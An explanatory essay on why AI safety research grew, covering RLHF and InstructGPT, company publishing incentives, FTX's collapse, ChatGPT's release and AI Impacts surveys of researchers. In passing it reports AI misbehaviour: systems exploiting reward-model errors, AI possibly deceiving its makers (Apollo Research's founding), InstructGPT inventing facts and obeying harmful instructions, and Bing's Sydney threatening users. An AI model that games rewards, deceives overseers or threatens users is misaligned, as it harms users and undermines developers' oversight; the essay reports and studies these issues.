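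MATS soon helped other people start organisations. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and later studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant in 2022, and he attended MATS in early 2023. He concluded that AI systems might deceive their makers and that nobody was testing for this, so he founded Apollo Research to run such tests. Money helped him act on his interest in safety before he had finished his PhD, but it did not create that interest, as he had been preparing for years before he received the grant.

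## Companies' need for controllable products, 2017–2026

AI companies have a reason to pay for some safety research even if none of their leaders fear human extinction, because customers don't want a language model that ignores their instructions, insults them or makes things up. Much of the field's growth may therefore have come from product budgets rather than donors. This is a version of the money explanation, but it also depends on AI progress, since companies had few language models worth selling before GPT-3.

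RLHF is the best case for examining the claim, because it started as safety research and became part of a very successful product.

### Training AI on people's choices

In reinforcement learning, somebody has to write a formula for what earns a reward. This is easy for a video game with a score but very hard for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. If the formula is slightly wrong, the system may earn a high reward without doing what anyone wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), connected this problem to Bostrom's and Russell's worries about AI with the wrong goals. They wrote that a way to communicate people's real aims to AI would be a significant step towards addressing those worries.

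The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the formula with people's judgements. Three things happened at the same time:

1. A simulated robot or game-playing program tried things out. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gave each moment in a clip a score and added up the scores.
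3. The robot or game player learned by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model.

If two clips have total scores of A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B), where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and scores of 2 and 1 give 73 per cent. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training changes the scores to match them more closely. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

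The reward model made the method practical. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, but here people judged less than 1 per cent of it. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They had to keep judging new clips during training, because otherwise the system could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

OpenAI had no chatbot to sell in 2017. Paul Christiano, who led the work on training AI from human judgements, first wrote about the approach in 2015. He recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on such expensive data was impractical. Worries about safety therefore explain this project better than product demand does. But other researchers had been teaching machines from human ratings for years, so somebody might have developed a similar method without those worries.

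### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, a version trained with human feedback, answered that people went to the Moon and sent back pictures.

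*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 requests, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

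Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, at 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. They had an interest in saying so, but the comparison gave any AI company a good commercial reason to hire people who knew how to do alignment work.

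The gains in safety were less consistent. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text it had been given, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It wrote about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased. Making the model easier to control also made it more useful to people who wanted to do harm. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when users told it to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

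In January 2022 InstructGPT became the default in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies use its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback, came out ten months later.

The InstructGPT team tried to reduce what it called the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that a safety method causes. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests. The team fixed most of this by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of training. The team also warned that companies might not use a safety method that greatly reduced a model's abilities. Commercial demand is therefore a reason to expect more research on safety methods that preserve or improve a product's abilities,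 but not on methods that make products worse.

### What companies publish

Company research leans towards work that is useful for products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, ten about making models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs, and nine about testing for dangerous abilities. None was about keeping control of an AI system that might be working against its developer.

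Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research could help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Human feedback did well on all three, but research on stopping AI from seeking power did badly, partly because the persistence and planning that make a system dangerous also make it good at long tasks.

Interpretability fits this pattern less well, because most customers never see the results and any improvement in products is indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. They otherwise left values out of their analysis, though they note that concern about AI risk was an important motive for founding all three companies. Their comparison therefore shows that companies had commercial reasons to do most of this research, but not that they did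 it for those reasons. It also misses unpublished work, which may be common for defences against attack because publishing them can help attackers get around them.

Companies often give "alignment" an ordinary meaning. A survey by Chalkidis, summarised in *Brainrot* (2026), found that the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude took it to mean making models helpful, harmless and truthful.

Commercial interests can also discourage research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers by five large AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Only about 4 per cent of their papers on generative AI dealt with risks from models in use, such as medical errors, misinformation or copyright violations. The universities' share was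 only slightly higher, at 6 per cent. The study searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so it probably missed some papers.

Companies have the best data on how their products cause harm, but publishing it could lead to lawsuits or lost sales. Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on these incentives and on the idea of existential risk, which directs attention to the model itself rather than to how people use it. Both would favour alignment research, so the pattern of papers can't show which mattered more.

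It is harder to find out how many people work on safety at these companies. In McAleese's rough headcount, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have 70 technical safety staff, about 12 per cent of the total, but the figure depends on what counts as safety work. The companies' share would be much larger if it included every engineer who uses RLHF to improve a chatbot.

### How the topics of safety papers changed

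*Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 study by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, shows how the topics of safety papers changed at ten leading conferences. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and kept any that seemed to be about safety, including doubtful cases. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182. The model assigned each of these a main topic from a list of 19, arranged in seven groups. On a sample of papers, a second model assigned the same group 85 per cent of the time.

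The table shows each group's share of safety papers, with the approximate number of papers that the share implies.

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19) | 32.5% (417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6) | 60% (770) |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (8) |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Agent foundations is the theory of how an ideal decision-maker would reason and act, and was MIRI's speciality. The second row combines three groups and includes a lot of red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Every paper labelled "capability control" is about alignment training, which includes RLHF, and not about containing dangerous AI, as the label might suggest.

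*Whose Safety?* connects the change to the spread of chat models. Companies need to stop users from tricking their chatbots into giving harmful answers, so this commercial need is a plausible cause. But the study did not record who funded the papers or which came from companies. Academics may have chosen the same topics because chatbots are easy to access and test.

Theoretical work's share of papers fell because the rest of the field grew, while the number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same. The 2020 shares are unreliable because there were only 34 safety papers that year.

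Interpretability is a problem for the view that product demand caused the growth. It was the largest single topic over the whole period, and its output grew about twentyfold, even though it has less obvious commercial value than human feedback. Scientific curiosity, safety concerns or better models to study may explain that increase more easily than companies' need for controllable products.

These conferences published little about the dangers that people in the field talk about most. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, or controlling untrustworthy AI. This probably undercounts the work done, because the study excluded workshops, preprints and company reports.

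### Growth or relabelling?

The case that product demand built much of the field rests partly on the computing power that companies had. OpenAI could train a model as large as GPT-3 to find out whether human feedback worked on it, which an independent researcher could not have done. By 2025 other papers had cited the resulting InstructGPT paper about 13,000 times, according to Strauss and colleagues. Even without that paper, OpenAI's safety and reliability research had more citations than any university's in their comparison, and so did Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's.

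However, the companies did not employ most safety researchers, since most recent safety papers at the leading conferences have no known link to an AI company, a safety organisation or a safety donor. If product demand brought in most of the new researchers, it did so mainly by giving people outside the companies powerful models to study and a popular method to improve.

Critics answer that much of this research is ordinary engineering with a new name. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to describe presenting general AI improvements as progress on safety. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

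"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper, tested whether supposed measures of safety really measure something else. It combined 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. It then checked whether models with higher ability scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the models ranked in the same order on ability and on a safety test.

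Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with ability. The ability tests correlated less with one another, at 67.5 per cent on average. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a better MT-Bench score and advertise the improvement as progress on alignment without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues also describe the objection that "alignment" has come to mean "business alignment", or getting AI to do tasks like summarising and writing code the way customers want.

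This is good evidence that MT-Bench is a poor measure of safety, but weaker evidence that research on human feedback has no safety value. InstructGPT shows that human feedback can make people prefer a model's answers without making the model bigger. A safety problem can also become less common as AI improves and still be worth working on. Ren and colleagues' results are most damaging to claims of progress that rely only on tests like MT-Bench.

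Critics also worry that commercial research leaves the field's original concerns underfunded. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to work on several topics, including risks from interactions among many AI systems and deliberately building deceptive models to study them. They thought progress on these topics might be slow unless governments, universities or philanthropists helped.

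Product research could have harmed agent foundations work only by drawing away people or money that would otherwise have gone there. The number of agent foundations papers held steady, which suggests that most of the commercially useful research added to that work rather than replacing it. But the field grew almost fortyfold, so one might have expected more than two extra theory papers a year. Some newcomers may have chosen RLHF because it offered better jobs, while others probably never had any interest in the theory.

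### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Some people in AI safety think RLHF did more harm than good because it made AI profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder problems. For example, when people cannot judge an AI system's work themselves, other AI systems might help by criticising it, but training a model on the resulting judgements uses much of the same machinery as RLHF. He didn't think all work on RLHF counted as alignment research, and wanted researchers to show how their work dealt with important failures.

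Christiano also thought RLHF had added little to AI companies' profits so far. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. Holding it back could even be dangerous, he thought, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then face a more sudden change. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

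A commenter found this very hard to believe because RLHF seemed to be almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT's success had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Anthropic, an OpenAI offshoot, was the only other company with a similar training system at the time.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models, that GPT-3 had improved in other ways since 2020, and that most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He added that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, was an expert in reinforcement learning and would have done "this or something else equally good". The commenter objected that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed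 up AI.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about the $10 billion once they had compared definitions. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer by one to four weeks, but this estimate covered the whole release, not just RLHF.

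Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users while calling itself Sydney. The commenter thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and saw its behaviour as evidence that a chatbot trained only by imitation could not succeed commercially. But the commenter was relying on another person's guess about the training, and Bing and ChatGPT may have differed in other ways.

Another commenter pointed out that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued in his defence, his work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing something earlier or differently can still matter. That applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so the argument depends on whether safety researchers or AI developers gained more from having RLHF earlier. If RLHF was as important to ChatGPT as its critics believe, safety researchers helped create the product that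 later brought their field so much attention.

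## November 2022: FTX collapses and ChatGPT appears

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. AI safety lost one of its largest donors in the same month that AI became a subject of everyday conversation. If the two events had happened years apart, the bankruptcy would have been a good test of the money explanation, and ChatGPT of the AI progress explanation. Because they came so close together, changes in the field in 2023 could reflect either event, or both having opposite effects.

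### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, part of FTX's charitable foundation, paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects. Its team included Nick Beckstead, who had reviewed nanotechnology for Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher William MacAskill. According to Fortune (2022), the fund launched in February 2022 and aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million.

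The fund gave money away in three ways. Staff picked some projects themselves. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69 of them. The fund also gave more than 100 people, known as regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects they thought promising. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, typically within 72 hours.

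The table shows where the first $132 million went, up to the early summer of 2022.

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
| Pandemics and recovery from catastrophes | 30 | $30 million |
| AI | 76 | $20 million |
| Everything else | 95 | $48 million |

AI had the most grants but only about 15 per cent of the money. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI grants, at an average of less than $200,000 each. The larger AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for alignment research at Cornell University. AI Impacts, a small research group, received $250,000 for a survey on when AI would exceed human performance. By August the AI total had reached about $32 million. Some of the money for effective altruism probably helped AI safety too, since the field recruited from that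 movement.

### Unpaid promises and repayment claims

Five members of the fund's team resigned in the week of the bankruptcy, and wrote in their letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Some grantees had made plans around money that never came. Others had been paid but faced claims for repayment, because a bankrupt company's creditors can often recover payments it made in the months before it failed. Many grantees paid after 11 August had to return the money.

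Fortune reported that the news organisation ProPublica was still expecting instalments in April 2023 and April 2024 from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations, which put the payments on hold. It is harder to tell how much of each award AI safety groups received, because the fund announced grants when it awarded them and did not always pay them.

The damage also depended on what these groups would have done without FTX. In a discussion below the resignation letter, someone from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, explained why it had taken FTX's money despite distrusting Bankman-Fried. Lightcone had preferred FTX to Open Philanthropy, another possible funder, partly because this left other donors with more to spend elsewhere and partly because it expected to have more independence.

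The Future Fund's staff had also expected that the best projects they picked themselves would mostly get funded without them, and their first months of grantmaking seemed to confirm this. They hoped that regrantors would find projects nobody else knew about. If both were true, the small AI grants enlarged the field more than their size suggests and were the hardest for another donor to replace.

### How other donors responded

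On 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. It still made some urgent grants and honoured existing promises. Karnofsky expected to become more selective because FTX's grantees would now need money from Open Philanthropy, its own assets had shrunk, and the field had more projects to fund than before.

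The second reason was that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, as Alexander Berger, who ran the organization with Karnofsky, reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Much of the loss came from a fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Open Philanthropy would probably have raised its standards even if FTX had survived.

To set a new standard, staff ranked nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's. They asked, roughly, which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. Then they worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With returns of 5 per cent a year after inflation, spending 8 per cent of the starting capital a year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5 per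 cent in about 50.

Karnofsky published the result in January 2023 in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. About 40 per cent of the previous 18 months' spending would have met the new standard outright, and another 30 per cent would have met it under certain conditions, such as needing little staff time to investigate. Karnofsky still expected total spending in these areas to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a donor.

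Open Philanthropy also invited applications from FTX grantees who had not received their money, or who wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees plan their next career steps, separate from its grants to organisations. Other large donors could contribute or ask Open Philanthropy to send them suitable applications.

The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) was less able to help. It raised its standards for grants at the end of 2022, and calculated that 28 per cent of its grants from earlier that year would not have met them. By July 2023 its reserves were just under $1 million, about a month's spending. It also relied on Open Philanthropy for much of its income.

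Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its support for AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, by McAleese, estimates that the fund spent about $7 million on it in 2022 and $13 million in the first funding round of 2023.

### Predictions for 2023

If money explains why AI safety grew, 2023 should have been a bad year for the field. Organisations should have hired fewer people, fewer new organisations should have opened, and the small projects that FTX had backed should have suffered most.

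The capability explanation instead predicts growth, with ChatGPT bringing in newcomers and new funders, including governments. Growth should have been fastest in policy, because politicians and the public had paid little attention to GPT-3.

The ideas explanation predicts a smaller change, since the arguments for AI safety were the same in December as in October. It predicts that people who already accepted them would carry on, even with less money. But ChatGPT could also have led more people to hear the arguments, so a rise in interest would not count strongly against this explanation.

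### What happened to the money

Private funding for AI safety probably fell by about a third. The totals below are rough sums of separate estimates for three large donors, not a published series.

| Donor | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $72 million | $46 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million (to August) | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $30 million |
| Total | $111 million | $76 million |

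*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an October 2023 survey of donors, reports McAleese's earlier projection that the main funders would give about 30 per cent less in 2023. It describes a fall as likely but the exact figure as doubtful, because the projection seemed to assume too little funding from Open Philanthropy.

The fall was about as large as FTX's contribution, because Tallinn's increase nearly made up for Open Philanthropy's decrease. Both changes are imprecise, though. Open Philanthropy made big multi-year grants in 2022, which make 2023 look worse by comparison. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving to all causes rose from about $18 million to an expected $30–42 million. Its AI giving seems to have risen by a larger proportion, but some of that apparent increase may come from how people classified its grants.

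Tallinn's 2023 donations don't clearly support the capability explanation. He made them after ChatGPT appeared, but Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him to support AI safety 14 years earlier. He may have given more in 2023 because AI had advanced, because FTX's collapse had left a funding gap, or because he had more to give.

New donors contributed less. The October survey counted five new grantmaking bodies since the start of the year. Four of them had committed up to $9.7 million between them, but some of that money came from Tallinn and other existing supporters. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, more than the three donors' total for the year. Whether funding rose or fell in 2023 therefore depends on whether government money is included.

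Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2023 that its grants on catastrophic risks had not increased much yet. It had spent the year hiring people who could make more grants later. In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and the wider catastrophic-risk team was trying to fill 16 jobs. Shortages of both money and people to assess applications were limiting the field's largest donor.

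### Public attention and newcomers

ChatGPT had a much clearer effect on public attention. Campos and Schiff describe how a specialist subject reached students, parents and office workers, who saw chatbots write homework and appear in search engines. Some organisations banned staff from using chatbots after private data leaked. Three events in 2023 then kept AI risk in the news for months: an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of professors and the heads of leading AI companies.

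Donors had helped to build the organisations behind two of these events. The Future of Life Institute published the letter, and the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy supported, published the statement. Open Philanthropy admitted that the degree of public interest surprised it. It also argued that without its early grants, fewer experienced people would have been ready to help and policymakers would have acted more slowly. That is plausible, but Open Philanthropy was judging its own work.

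According to Campos and Schiff, the attention also brought many talented people into the field and moved much of its effort from technical research to policy. They do not give yearly figures for job openings or training programme applications, which would show whether interest rose sharply after November 2022.

Grant applications are a partial substitute. The October survey reports that two new funding sources drew many applicants, with about 600 applications to Lightspeed Grants and 500 to the Nonlinear Network. It also quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who said in July 2023 that funders of alignment research had usually lacked good projects to fund in earlier years but now mostly lacked money.

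This pattern may reflect a surge of interest after ChatGPT, but FTX's collapse could also have produced it by leaving people with good projects to look for a new donor. The Future Fund's open call, which covered many causes besides AI, had drawn more applications before ChatGPT existed. Wentworth also dated the change to the previous month or two, about half a year after both events. By then the field could have grown and donors could have become more selective.

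### New organisations

The private part of the field shows no clear dip in new technical organisations after FTX's collapse. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 14 new technical organisations in 2022 and 10 in 2023, a drop that a supporter of the money explanation could read as damage from the collapse. But five of the 14 were professors' research groups, and one of the 10 was Britain's AI Security Institute. Leaving these out gives nine in both years.

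Differences this small could also come from errors in the dates. For example, the list gives 2023 as the founding year of a group that studies alignment in complex systems, but McAleese's funding overview shows the Survival and Flourishing Fund giving it $425,000 in 2022. METR, also listed under 2023, grew out of an existing team at the Alignment Research Center.

New non-technical organisations became more common, as the capability explanation predicts. They included government bodies and campaign groups, which had not relied on FTX. Losing FTX therefore probably didn't stop the field's growth, but this doesn't show that private money was unimportant, because most of it remained.

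### Why this is a flawed natural experiment

The two shocks of November 2022 may have partly cancelled out. If FTX's collapse alone would have shrunk the field by 20 per cent and ChatGPT alone would have expanded it by 40 per cent, the combined result might look much the same as if neither event had made much difference and the field had kept growing at a moderate rate.

Besides removing money, FTX's failure embarrassed effective altruism, the movement from which AI safety recruited, because Bankman-Fried had been its most famous donor and had committed fraud. Some people may have stayed away for that reason even if they could have found a job. If so, blaming a fall in recruitment on lost grants alone would overestimate the effect of money.

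The financial shock is hard to isolate because Open Philanthropy's losses made it worse, while Tallinn's increased giving softened it. AI Impacts, for example, received $341,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, more than FTX had given it for its survey. Because the field could find replacement donors, FTX's collapse is a poor test of what would happen to a field without any.

FTX had funded AI safety for less than a year. Few organisations had had time to build a large staff around its grants, so there was less to lose than there would have been after five years. The loss of money it was expected to give may have mattered more than the loss of money it was already paying. The October survey estimated that FTX's collapse reduced expected funding for effective altruist causes by several hundred million dollars a year. Some planned organisations may never have opened, and these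 would not appear in any count of closures or redundancies.

Organisations do not shrink as soon as a donor disappears. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants were still paying salaries in 2023, and some of its other grants lasted longer. Organisations also take time to set up, so several that opened in 2023 may owe more to the plentiful funding of early 2022 than to the events of that November.

### Comparing groups that relied on FTX with groups that did not

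A better test would compare organisations within AI safety. All of them experienced the release of ChatGPT, but only some lost a large part of their income. Suppose groups that had relied on FTX for half their budget grew by 10 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while groups with no FTX money grew by 40 per cent. The 30-percentage-point gap would be a first estimate of how much losing FTX money slowed growth in the first group.

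This assumes that the two sets of groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is doubtful. FTX's regrantors looked for new and little-known projects, which often fail even when their funding is secure. Open Philanthropy then funded the ones it thought most promising, so the groups that stayed unfunded would probably be weaker than average.

Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing FTX grantees who received their full grant in the spring of 2022 with those who were still waiting for approved grants in November. The same fund chose both groups, and the date of payment was partly luck. The study would need records of who received what and when. It would also have to follow people as well as organisations, since a researcher who lost a grant might have joined an AI company and continued the same work.

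Anyone counting closures would also have to find out why the projects closed. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone, one of FTX's grantees, shut down one of its main programmes because it worried the programme might be helping to speed up AI. Without knowing that reason, someone could easily blame the closure on the loss of FTX.

### Comparing AI safety with pandemic prevention

Pandemic prevention lost the same donor but had no equivalent of ChatGPT's release. It had more to lose, since the Future Fund had given it about 50% more than it had given AI, including $10 million for HelixNano, a startup working on a COVID vaccine. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both fields and applied the same pause and ranking exercise to both. If the two fields had been growing at similar rates before November 2022 and AI safety grew faster afterwards, that would be evidence that ChatGPT had helped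 AI safety.

The available figures support this. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) finds that Open Philanthropy's AI funding rose while its funding for other catastrophic risks stayed near its level of the previous five years. One commenter doubted that the other fields had held steady, because several organisations that study catastrophic risks had shrunk. But those organisations depended partly on other donors, and most did not work mainly on pandemics.

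These figures cover one donor's spending, so they do not measure how many people or projects wanted to enter each field. Open Philanthropy had been increasing its AI grants since 2015 and might have favoured AI after 2022 even without ChatGPT. Interest in pandemics may also have been falling as COVID became less disruptive, which would widen the gap for a reason unrelated to AI. The fields also overlapped, since some of Open Philanthropy's grantees were studying whether language models could help people with little training make dangerous pathogens.

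The comparison gives modest support to the view that AI progress attracted money to AI safety, mainly from a donor who already cared about it. It also suggests that a field did not need ChatGPT to survive FTX's collapse, because work on pandemics lost FTX's money too and Open Philanthropy kept funding it at roughly the old level.

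## What AI researchers say changed their minds, 2014–2026

Most AI researchers have never depended on money from AI safety donors, so their opinions are a better test of the explanations based on ideas and AI progress than the careers of people at safety organisations, who needed grants to do their work. The evidence comes from surveys of ordinary researchers and from a few famous ones who explained publicly why they had or had not become worried.

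### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. It writes to everyone it can reach who recently published at leading conferences. The 2016 and 2022 surveys each covered two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three surveys. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the blogger Scott Alexander quotes the main figures in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

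| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want more priority for safety research | Give 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome | Give 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment | Even odds of AI beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 49% | | | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68% | 48% | | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 38% | 41–51%, depending on wording | 2047 |
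| 2024 | 1,580 | | 72% | | Over half | |

The 2024 response rate was probably lower than the others. Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who did not answer that year. If 20,000 people did not answer and 1,580 did, the response rate would be about 7 per cent.

The two risk columns come from different questions. For the first, AI Impacts asked all respondents how likely it was that the long-run effect of highly advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the second, it asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the 2024 figure should be compared with the 41 to 51 per cent of 2023. The figure may have risen slightly between those years, or not at all.

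AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. A respondent who wanted more research on biased algorithms could therefore say that safety research should get more priority without being worried about extinction. In 2023 half the respondents saw bias listed among the examples, but listing it did not affect the results.

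### Concern rose before ChatGPT

Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by only two more in the following year. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people answered this question in the early surveys (167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022), but if both groups were random samples, the true increase over that period was probably between 10 and 28 points.

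Researchers became more concerned, but not because they expected powerful AI at an earlier date. Their forecast for AI that beats people at every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, their answer to AI Impacts' question about every occupation moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164. Forecasts for 15 of 18 specific tasks also moved later. The expected date for AI that beats people at every task was still somewhat closer in 2022, because six years had passed and it had hardly changed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put that date at 2059, which was 37 years away, compared with 45 years in 2016.

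After ChatGPT the pattern reversed. Within 14 months, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for when it could automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Yet support for safety research hardly changed, and the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. If researchers worry about AI mainly because it seems close, that share should have risen.

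This is a problem for the simplest capability explanation, but AI progress could have contributed to the rise in other ways. Companies were using AI much more widely in 2022 than in 2016, and researchers had seen GPT-3. AI Impacts did not ask its question between those years, so its surveys can't show how much of the rise came before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The respondents were also mostly different people each time. AI research was growing quickly, and newcomers may have been more concerned than existing researchers. If so, the rise could have happened with few individuals changing their minds.

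The wording of the question could also understate concern after 2022. AI Impacts asked how much priority society should give safety research compared with what it currently gave, and by October 2023 governments and companies were giving it more attention. A researcher who wanted the same amount of safety work in both years might have answered "more" in 2022 and "about the same" in 2023.

The 2022 figure is also weak because only 73 per cent of respondents finished that survey, compared with 95 per cent in 2023. In the extreme case, where everyone who left early missed the safety question and none of them wanted safety to have more priority, the true share in 2022 would be about 50 per cent, and the rise would have come after ChatGPT. If 49 per cent of them wanted more priority, as in 2016, the share would be 63 per cent, and most of the rise would still have come before ChatGPT.

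### Wording, non-response and funders

Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely a machine was to beat humans at every task by a given year, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. It asked others how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and they said 17. Forecasts for "every occupation" were about 70 years later than those for "every task", although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. These differences are larger than the 13-year shift after ChatGPT, but they do not explain it, because AI Impacts used the same wordings before and after.

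The answers about extinction were inconsistent too. One group gave a median chance of 5 per cent that future AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment. A different group gave a 10 per cent chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. The exact numbers therefore mean little. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 5 per cent, and this inconsistency is a reason to distrust them.

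An experiment on college graduates gives more reason for caution. Those who saw examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower than those who did not. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly. In her surveys, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had not.

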